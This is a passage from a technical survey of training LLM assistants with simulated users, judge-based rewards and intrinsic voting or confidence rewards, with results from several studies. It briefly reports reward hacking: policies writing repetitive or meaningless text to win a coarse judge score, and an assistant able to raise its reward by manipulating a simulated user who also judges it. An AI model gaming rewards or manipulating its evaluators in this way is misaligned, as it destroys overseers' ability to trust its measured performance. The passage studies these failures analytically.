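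Task success is better evidence because it depends on a reference or a set of tests, although a language model judged whether the mathematics answers were correct. Relying on a simulated user also limits every measure. If GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing, the policy may have adapted partly to how one model answers questions.

The judge's score can also lead to reward hacking. Volcano Engine Developer Services' *How CollabLLM Redefines LLM Collaboration with Multi‑Turn Training* reports that policies sometimes learned to write repetitive or meaningless text when the score was too coarse. To address this, the developers combined the score with task success and a token penalty, filtered out badly formatted replies, and had the judge score understanding, clarification and suggestions separately.

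### The human work that remains

Wu and colleagues correctly say that their method generates data and trains online without human annotation, since nobody labelled replies or took part in the training conversations. But people supplied the articles used as writing goals, other researchers prepared the benchmarks that provided the tests and reference answers, and the team wrote the instructions for the simulated user and the judge. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama may also introduce human preferences from their own training.

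The paper also says that the method generalizes across diverse tasks because it needs no annotation. This applies most directly to tasks that have a reference, because the success term requires a known good result. Advice on a disagreement with a colleague has no such reference. A developer could replace the reference with a rubric, but that brings the weaknesses described in the previous section. Dropping the success term would leave only the judge and the token penalty, which were enough to reward useless questions in the tokenizing example.

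### Rewarding the likely reaction

Simulating several conversations for every reply takes a lot of compute. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) used less by replacing the simulation with a calculation of how likely the user would be to react with praise rather than a complaint.

They divided helpfulness into understanding, engagingness and instruction-following, and wrote ten positive and ten negative reactions for each. "That makes perfect sense!" is a positive reaction for understanding, and "That makes no sense!" is a negative one. A language model then calculates how probable each reaction would be as the user's next message, without writing a message itself. For each quality, the score is

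$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x, y)$$

where $F^+$ and $F^-$ are the positive and negative reactions. The final reward is the average over the three qualities. If the positive reactions to a reply have an average log-probability of −12 and the negative ones −15, the score is 3. A reply with averages of −14 and −13 scores −1. Long or unusual phrases are improbable after any reply, but the same phrases serve for every reply, so this has little effect on the ranking.

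To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues sampled several replies to each of 100,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring and ran DPO or a related method. This improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.45%. As a reward model, the method matched strong models trained on large sets of human or GPT-4 labels across 12 benchmarks. The scores improved further when the team took the model that calculates the probabilities and fine-tuned it on 100,000 pieces of written feedback, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten as remarks a user might make. The improved version therefore does depend on a commercial model.

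Follow-up likelihood probably does not remove the bias against questions. A user who receives a clarifying question will usually answer it, which makes both praise and complaints unlikely. The score then compares two sets of improbable reactions and does not reflect the better answer that the question makes possible. AlpacaEval would not reveal this weakness because it tests replies to single requests.

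### UserRL and credit for each turn

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole conversations, as CollabLLM does, but does not branch into several futures after each reply. The policy attempts each task eight times, and training compares the completed conversations. At a maximum of 16 turns each, the eight conversations require up to 128 simulated turns. CollabLLM's settings would require up to 120, with four candidate replies at each of five turns. The two methods therefore need similar amounts of simulation, but CollabLLM tests individual replies, while in UserRL each turn's contribution to the result has to be inferred afterwards.

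A team at Salesforce and the University of Illinois built eight environments. In TelepathyGym, for example, the policy asks questions to find out what the user is thinking of, and in TravelGym it asks about preferences and recommends a booking. A language model writes the user's messages, but rules track progress on the task, so the reward includes no general score for engagement. PersuadeGym has no correct answer, and the policy succeeds by changing the simulated user's attitude.

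Most questions earn no reward on the turn in which the policy asks them. Training on these raw rewards collapsed because useful questions received no credit. One remedy is reward-to-go, which gives a turn credit for what happens later:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the raw reward at turn $j$, $T$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for distant rewards. Suppose the policy asks two questions, then guesses correctly and receives a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, its three turns are credited with 0.64, 0.8 and 1.

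GRPO also needs one score for the whole conversation. One option is to sum the rewards, which gives 1 for a correct guess on any turn. Another is reward-to-go from the first turn, which discounts later rewards, so a correct guess scores 0.64 on turn three and 0.33 on turn six. Qian and colleagues compared these two scores and three ways of assigning credit to turns: equal credit, reward-to-go, and a rescaling that gives a turn with no reward a value of 0.5.

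| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Reward-to-go | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Rescaled | Reward-to-go | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Reward-to-go | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

These are averages over all eight environments, three of which the team kept out of training. The score for the conversation mattered more than the credit for each turn. Reward-to-go did better than the sum even though the evaluation gave no bonus for speed. GRPO may help explain this, because if all eight attempts at a task succeed, their sums are equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Reward-to-go still separates quick attempts from slow ones.

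UserRL also relied on a stronger model at the start. Before reinforcement learning, the policies imitated conversations in which GPT-4o played both the assistant and the user. Without this stage, their performance plateaued early and at a lower level.

Qwen3-32B played the user during reinforcement learning and GPT-4o did in the tests, so the gains carried over to a different simulator. Policies trained with GPT-4o as the user generally did even better. Qian and colleagues suggest that using the same simulator in training and testing probably helped, which is a reason for caution about CollabLLM's results with GPT-4o-mini.

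When people replaced GPT-4o in two of the guessing games, the 4-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 in one game and from 0.61 to 0.78 in the other. GPT-4o typically answered with little more than "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and offered hints. The test included only trained policies, so it shows that they could use human help but not that training had made them better at working with people.

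## Whether training on simulated users helps real people

Most tests of assistants trained on simulated users also use simulated users, so they don't show whether real people benefit. To find out, researchers have compared how people and simulators behave on the same tasks, and have had people use the assistants.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and retail orders. Each task gives the customer a goal and a few facts, such as a name and postcode, and gives the agent a database, tools and company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. For the human version, they recruited Americans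 online. Three separate groups of them each covered all 165 tasks, and participants completed a survey about the agent after every conversation. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The team compared simulated and human customers on six measures. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, how customers give out information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors. Each of the four averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a count is $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, their similarity is

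$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

The similarity score is 100 when the counts are equal. People wrote 29.0% of their messages in three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, for a similarity of 6.7. Polite words such as "please" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of 47.6.

The fifth measure compares the agent's success rate with simulated and human customers at five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's survey ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and its lowest mark was 45.1, for communication style. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while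 the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

Most general-purpose models playing customers were easier for the agent to serve than people were. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the exact order, named a refund method and finished in three turns. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

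Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-level scale. Its overall performance rating was too high by 18% of the scale, although it slightly underrated task completion. This matters for training because methods such as CollabLLM include a model's rating of the conversation in the reward.

The benchmark's own check of the final database didn't match people's judgements either. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Some disagreement is to be expected, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, and the check usually gives full marks when the agent correctly refuses a request that breaks company rules.

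Better prompting did not close the gap in a small experiment on 50 tasks. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

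The participants were also playing assigned roles, and someone who has really lost a refund may be less patient. The behavioural counts rely on word lists, so they record an angry word as a reaction to an error even if the agent made none. These limits affect the exact scores more than the broad finding that simulated customers are unusually cooperative. An assistant trained on them gets little practice with vague or uncooperative users, but measuring how much that matters would require a test with people.

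### CollabLLM's user study

Wu and colleagues ran such a test with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing on a topic chosen from a list. They first jotted down some rough ideas, then exchanged at least eight messages with one of three assistants, without knowing which. The assistants were the original Llama-3.1-8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, and CollabLLM. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three turns, then rated the finished document and the whole interaction on the same scale.

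CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. They rated 56.9% of CollabLLM's documents as very good, compared with 39.3% for the original model. 63.8% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose as the conversation went on.

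These percentages are based on about 60 people per assistant. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap in document ratings this large about 5% of the time, and a gap in engagement this large about 2% of the time. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study may also have underestimated the time saved, because nobody could finish in fewer than eight exchanges.

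Participants' comments suggest that the questions helped, though not always. One person liked being made to consider "things you never thought of", but another complained about having to repeat information. A participant complained more strongly about repetition from the prompted model, saying it asked the same questions "over and over".

The study shows that the method as a whole improved a writing assistant, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated user, because CollabLLM also differed from the original model in its training data and reward.

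### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO. To isolate the simulator's effect, they changed only the simulated user and kept the judges and their instructions the same. For each conversation, a language model summarised what a real WildChat user had wanted. The simulated user saw this summary, but the assistant did not. After at most five exchanges, two judges who also saw the summary scored the conversation from 0 to 10.

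All the simulated users in the main comparison were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The simplest followed the role-playing prompt from CollabLLM. A second used the same prompt but opened with the real user's first message. A third added a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

For the fourth, the team fine-tuned the model on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, the same approach Naous, Laban and colleagues used in 2025 to build UserLM. The model learns to predict what the user typed next and when the user ended the conversation. This version also opened with a real first message.

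Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat conversations that they excluded from training. The assistant writes the next reply, and other models check it against a list of about 11 questions specific to that conversation. The team then tested two of the trained assistants with people.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Win rate over the untrained assistant with people |
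|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model, real first message, varied personas | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fine-tuned on real users, real first message | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the test with people, 283 participants worked on the same three kinds of writing as CollabLLM's participants. Two assistants answered side by side for at least five turns. At each turn, the participant chose the better reply and the conversation continued from it. A tie counted as half a win. The 50.6% win rate for role-playing has a 95% confidence interval of 46.5% to 54.9%, so training against that simulator produced no detectable benefit. The interval for the fine-tuned simulator, 54.3% to 61.8%, is above 50%. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one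 trained with role-playing 57.3% of the time.

In their comments, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but sometimes too wordy. They praised the assistant trained with role-playing for its complete, well-structured drafts, but criticised its writing as stiff and full of bullet points.

The two assistants that people tried were trained with simulators that differed in both fine-tuning and opening messages. The role-playing simulator invented its openings, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. On WildBench, giving the role-playing simulator real openings raised its assistant's win rate from 55.4% to 59.9%. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant still won 60.0% of direct comparisons with that assistant there. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add something beyond realistic openings, but the test with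 people does not separate the two effects.

Training on real conversations may also help without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to unfinished WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. On WildBench, this assistant did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of direct comparisons.

WildBench favours the simpler method because both involve writing one reply to an existing conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Nobody tested the simpler method on people, so the study does not show whether a simulator is worth the computing time. A simulator run took about 600 GPU-hours and produced around 100,000 conversations.

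The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over role-playing also depended on the task. On WildBench, the simulator raised the share of satisfied checklist questions by 12.9 percentage points for creative writing, 11.8 for role-play requests and 10.2 for editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which training with more realistic simulated users does not teach. These results come from models grading single replies, and the study with people included only writing.

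### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Using stronger models to role-play users did not clearly produce better assistants, which suggests that role-playing does not fail simply because the model is too weak. Suh and colleagues repeated the version with varied personas using two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench in 60.0% and 63.3% of comparisons, compared with 61.3% for the original simulator, and none of these differences was significant.

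Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. Simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters led to win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, although the gain from 7 to 14 billion was not significant. One likely reason is that a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately, whereas a larger instruction-following model mostly becomes more fluent at role-playing.

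The team also had each assistant talk to simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the average judge score out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real first message | Trained with role-playing, real first message, personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
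| Role-playing, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, real first message, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because some simulated users are harder to satisfy. Within each row, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest, even with simulated users it had not trained with. The assistant trained with plain role-playing scored almost as high with its own simulator but about 10 points lower with both fine-tuned simulators. The top assistant's lead over the one trained on role-playing with real openings also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on.

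Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant on unfamiliar simulators can be a practical substitute for testing it on people. The ranking in the table supports this, but the size of the gains does not. Training with plain role-playing raised the score from 60.9 to 72.9 even when the assistant was tested with the fine-tuned simulator, yet people showed no preference for the trained assistant. The scores came from the same judges that had supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to score well with them in ways that carry over to any simulated user. A test that changes the simulator but keeps the judges can miss this.

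### What could reconcile the two studies

Two studies with people reached different results, but the studies differ in enough respects that both could be right. CollabLLM trained against a role-playing simulator and improved satisfaction, whereas Suh and colleagues used almost the same role-playing prompt and found no improvement.

One difference is that the Berkeley judges gave a single score for helpfulness, whereas CollabLLM's reward compared the result with a reference and penalised length. Without a length penalty, training put less pressure on the Berkeley assistants to keep replies short, and some participants complained about length. CollabLLM's simulated user also knew the target article, so its answers could steer the assistant towards a specific, well-written text even if they didn't sound like a real user's. A simulator that sees only a sentence about the goal has to invent the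 details.

The assistants also differed in size and training. The Berkeley assistant had 3 billion parameters and learned only from its own replies, whereas CollabLLM had 8 billion and was first trained on GPT-4o's replies. Wu and colleagues' user study did not include an assistant trained on GPT-4o's replies without the whole-conversation reward. Including one would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from GPT-4o's replies.

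The studies also differed in what participants judged. In CollabLLM's study, each participant talked to one assistant and rated the whole conversation, so the rating could reflect the later benefit of a useful early question. In the Berkeley study, participants compared two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. If one assistant asked who would read a blog post and the other wrote a draft straight away, a participant who picked the draft would never answer the question. This design could therefore hide the benefit that CollabLLM trains for. It was also unsuited to measuring time saved, because participants had to read two replies and explain their choice at every turn.

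Side-by-side comparison has the advantage that each participant judged both assistants on the same request, which removes differences between generous and strict raters. The test was also sensitive enough to detect a preference produced by the fine-tuned simulator, so insensitivity alone can't explain the null result for role-playing.

Together, the studies suggest that training with a role-playing simulator can be part of a method that helps people write, but the role-playing itself may contribute little without a good reward and strong starting data. Neither study tested CollabLLM's full method with a fine-tuned simulator, so they don't show how much a more realistic simulated user would add to it.

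### Resemblance to people and value in training

Zhou and colleagues also tested four models that others had fine-tuned to behave like people, and all four scored poorly on the User-Sim Index. UserLM-8B, built in much the same way as the simulator that worked best in the Berkeley study, scored 62.0, lower than most of the general-purpose models. A developer who relied on the index alone would have rejected the approach that trained the better assistant.

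The task can explain much of this. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief and keep track of names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM learned from open-ended chats in which users had no script. It sometimes took the agent's role, opening with a line such as "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". Its messages also averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers or email addresses, compared with 2.6 in messages from people.

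Agents succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realistic difficulty. Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to have the same problem with the long briefs of τ-bench.

The index also combines abilities whose importance depends on how the simulator is used in training. UserLM scored 80.0 for reactions to errors, above GPT-4o's 72.4, but only 50.8 for how it gives out information and 67.4 for agreement with people's survey ratings. A simulator needs to fill in surveys well if it supplies the reward, but not if it only writes the user's messages, since a separate judge can then supply the reward.

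All the behavioural measures compare averages, so a simulator can match people's overall rate of complaints while complaining at the wrong moments. An assistant learns from what happens after each reply, so badly timed complaints could mislead it without lowering the index. Suh and colleagues found that only some measures of human likeness tracked the quality of the trained assistant. Message length, similarity of meaning and stopping at the right point broadly agreed with the ranking on WildBench, but average word length and capitalisation did not.

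Two other differences complicate the comparison. UserLM-8B is smaller than the 14-billion-parameter simulator in the main Berkeley experiments, and the other three fine-tuned models in Zhou and colleagues' test had different purposes. CoSER, for example, was trained to play literary characters. It scored 67.2, ahead of many general-purpose models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning on real users, but they suggest that a simulator should be trained on conversations like those the developer plans to use it for.

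### Newer simulators

Recent work tries to combine the realism of fine-tuned simulators with the ability to follow a brief. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), a team led from Meta, trained Qwen3.5-based simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained the models to predict users' messages in real conversations.

It then used ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The simulator learned from these reports to write a private thought before its public message. Ordinary logs usually omit users' reasons, so they may not show whether someone who rephrased a request was correcting a misunderstanding or had a new idea.

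In the last stage, Phan and colleagues trained the simulator with reinforcement learning on a mixture of simulation tasks. One task taught it 13 habits the team had identified in real users, such as gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. The simulator was trained on these in conversations with a customer-support agent. It was rewarded for showing the habit at a suitable point, sounding natural and staying consistent with the facts, and penalised for announcing the habit instead of acting it out.

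The 9-billion-parameter version outscored GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on four benchmarks of user simulation, including one based on Zhou and colleagues' index. Its largest reported lead was on RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones. It scored 94.0 on that benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. Fine-tuned simulators can therefore score well on resemblance to real users if they are trained to follow a role as well as imitate users' messages.

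Phan and colleagues also report that τ-bench is still too easy when frontier models play the customer. With these simulated customers, GPT-5.5 as the agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks, compared with 63.6% for human customers. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with human customers, but with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues' human figure comes from that study, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer.

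The team then trained agents in the UserRL environments against a frozen copy of the simulator. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine. A further technique uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads a reply, the simulated user's thought about it and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent sees this note and recalculates the probability of each token in the original reply. Training reinforces each token with weight

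$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y_k \mid H, h) - \log \pi(y_k \mid H)]\big)$$

where $H$ is the conversation so far, $h$ the note, $y_k$ the token and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the note affects the weight. The earlier tokens of the reply are also part of the context in both terms. With $\beta = 1$, a token that the note makes three times as likely gets a weight of 0.75, one it leaves unchanged gets 0.5, and one it makes a third as likely gets 0.25. The usual task reward still applies alongside. The technique raised the average from 29.54 to 31.09, and the finished agent needs neither the notes nor the thoughts. All nine users in these tests were language models, so the gains show transfer between simulators, which the Berkeley results suggest is encouraging but insufficient.

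One of the nine was Ditto-8B, another recent simulator. Phan and colleagues describe it as a single model trained on many simulation tasks at once. The model receives written feedback on its attempts and produces improved versions, and training optimises these together with its ordinary responses. On the conversation part of SOUL, one of the benchmarks Phan and colleagues used, Ditto scored 61.7, higher than the frontier models but well below the 75.1 of the larger MIMESIS. These scores measure how well Ditto plays a user, not whether people would prefer an assistant trained with it.

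Most simulators only write messages, and a separate judge scores the assistant's replies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) at Google and Georgia Tech trained a simulated user that also produces the reward. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. Before each message after the first, the simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply. The evaluation includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few words of feedback, if any. It also records whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user's reaction is praise, criticism or neutral.

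Real users rarely leave such evaluations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations, including what the user said next. It classed 84.6% of reactions as neutral, 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise. The simulator then learned to produce both the evaluation and the message. Its evaluations are therefore based partly on Gemini's inferences, whereas the thoughts in ThoughtTrace came from users themselves.

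On held-out conversations, the 27-billion-parameter version's ratings correlated at 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for a prompted model of the same size and 0.49 for a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also inferred the reference ratings, which may favour it in this comparison. Naous and colleagues ran another test on conversations that real users had rated, and again found closer agreement with the users' ratings than prompted models of the same size achieved.

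The private evaluations also made the simulator more hesitant to criticise. A simulator fine-tuned only on users' messages was therefore slightly better at criticising the assistant when real users had done so. An assistant trained on too little criticism may get credit for replies that would have annoyed a person.

When Naous and colleagues used the simulator's own ratings as the reward, the trained assistants performed about as well as those trained with an external judge, and training needed less than half the computation. The comparison with real users' ratings tests the reward signal but does not by itself show that people prefer the resulting assistant. When one model is both user and judge, the assistant can also raise its reward by influencing the simulated user's opinion, including through manipulation.

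A frozen simulator's data also becomes outdated as training changes the assistant, and none of these training methods prevents this. The users in the WildChat data behind the Berkeley simulator were replying to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the assistant's replies become less like those models' replies, the simulator has to predict how people would react to text that nobody in its data had seen. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation from a point in a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But a short simulation may end before the benefit of a clarifying question appears. Another option is to release the improved assistant, collect new conversations with people and retrain the simulator on them, but this brings back some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

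## Rewards from a model's own agreement and confidence

A program computes intrinsic rewards from the policy's own responses or probabilities, so they need no second model. Judges and simulated users are usually separate models, and their errors can pass into the policy. Intrinsic rewards rest on the assumption that a model is more likely to be right when its answers agree or when it gives them a high probability. Researchers have tested these rewards mainly on mathematics, where a program can check whether two final answers match without the correct answer.

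### Voting on the answer

The best-known method takes a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 responses to each question, extracted the final answers with a program and treated the most common one as correct:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) = \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in response $y$, and $\hat a$ is the most common answer in the sample. The team trained the policy with GRPO on 32 of the 64 responses and took a new vote each time a question came up again. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the training questions came from the same benchmarks the team then tested the policy on. People wrote the questions, but the training used none of their answers.

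| Accuracy before and after TTRL | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved nearly as much as a copy trained on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised the model's scores on the others.

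The vote often picked a wrong answer on the hardest questions. On AIME 2024, it was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses, so when the vote was wrong, most wrong responses still differed from it and correctly earned nothing. Suppose the right answer is 12, two of ten responses give 5, and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. The vote picks 5, but eight of the ten rewards are still correct because those eight responses earn nothing.

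That accuracy figure overstates how well the method works, because the two responses that earn a reward are both wrong. Whenever the vote picks a wrong answer, training reinforces only responses that give that answer. Lucky hits are also less likely on multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers are spread over only a few options. This may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA.

The size of the majority gives some indication of whether its answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between were unpredictable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives a positive label only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Requiring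 strong agreement does not help when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

### Rewarding confidence

Other methods skip the vote and reward each response for the confidence with which the policy wrote it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several of them. RLIF (reinforcement learning from internal feedback) rewards "self-certainty", and RENT rewards low entropy:

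$$r_{\text{RLIF}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad r_{\text{RENT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. The entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log \pi$ over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the policy gives one token a probability of 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

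Suppose there are only four possible tokens. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.25, the reward at that position is 0 under RLIF and −1.39 under RENT. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the reward is 2.08 under RLIF and −0.17 under RENT. Both rewards rise with the policy's confidence, whether or not the response is right.

### How voting concentrates probability

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows what one round of voting does. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their factor is $e^{1/\beta}$, while the factor for all others is 1. If $p$ is the total probability of responses with the majority answer, the sum before rescaling is $p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)$. The majority answer's new share, and the new share of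 any other answer that started at $q$, are therefore

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad q' = \frac{q}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and various other answers 25%. In the first round the divisor is $0.40 \times 2.718 + 0.60 = 1.687$. If each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, the shares change as follows.

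| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Right answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the answer that started at 40% had been correct, accuracy would have risen to 93% by the same arithmetic. He and colleagues call this process sharpening, because training concentrates probability on whatever the model already favoured.

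The calculation uses each round's policy as the reference for the next. If the original policy were the reference throughout, the majority answer would stay at 0.64 however long training continued. But developers normally use a far weaker penalty or none. With $\beta = 0.005$, the factor is $e^{200}$, so even a fixed reference would leave almost all the probability on the majority answer. This may be why a penalty of that size delayed collapse by only about 40 steps in He and colleagues' experiments, although they suggest that the reward and the penalty pulled the policy back and forth.

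He et al. prove that repeated rounds of voting and updating drive the majority answer's share to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and every update raises its share. Responses with that answer keep their relative probabilities, while the probability of all other responses falls to 0. A rising share could still level off below 1, so the proof in the appendix uses a stronger version of the second assumption, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

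The theorem gives a convergence rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, the factor by which each round multiplies the gap between the majority's share and 1. According to the appendix, this rate is exact only if every round reaches its optimum, whereas actual training takes one gradient step per round. If each step covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the optimum, the rate is $1 - \eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, a fully optimised round shrinks the gap to 37% of its previous size, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance shrinks it only to 94%. Both rates apply only once the share is close to 1. In the example above, the three rounds multiply the gap by 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41.

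In a test on four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 responses to each, the majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the responses and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps. The majority answer never changed, but it is less certain to stay the same with fewer responses. If the policy in the example wrote only eight responses, the right answer would outnumber the wrong one in about 36% of votes, and training would then reinforce the right answer. Chance in the first few rounds can therefore decide which answer takes over.

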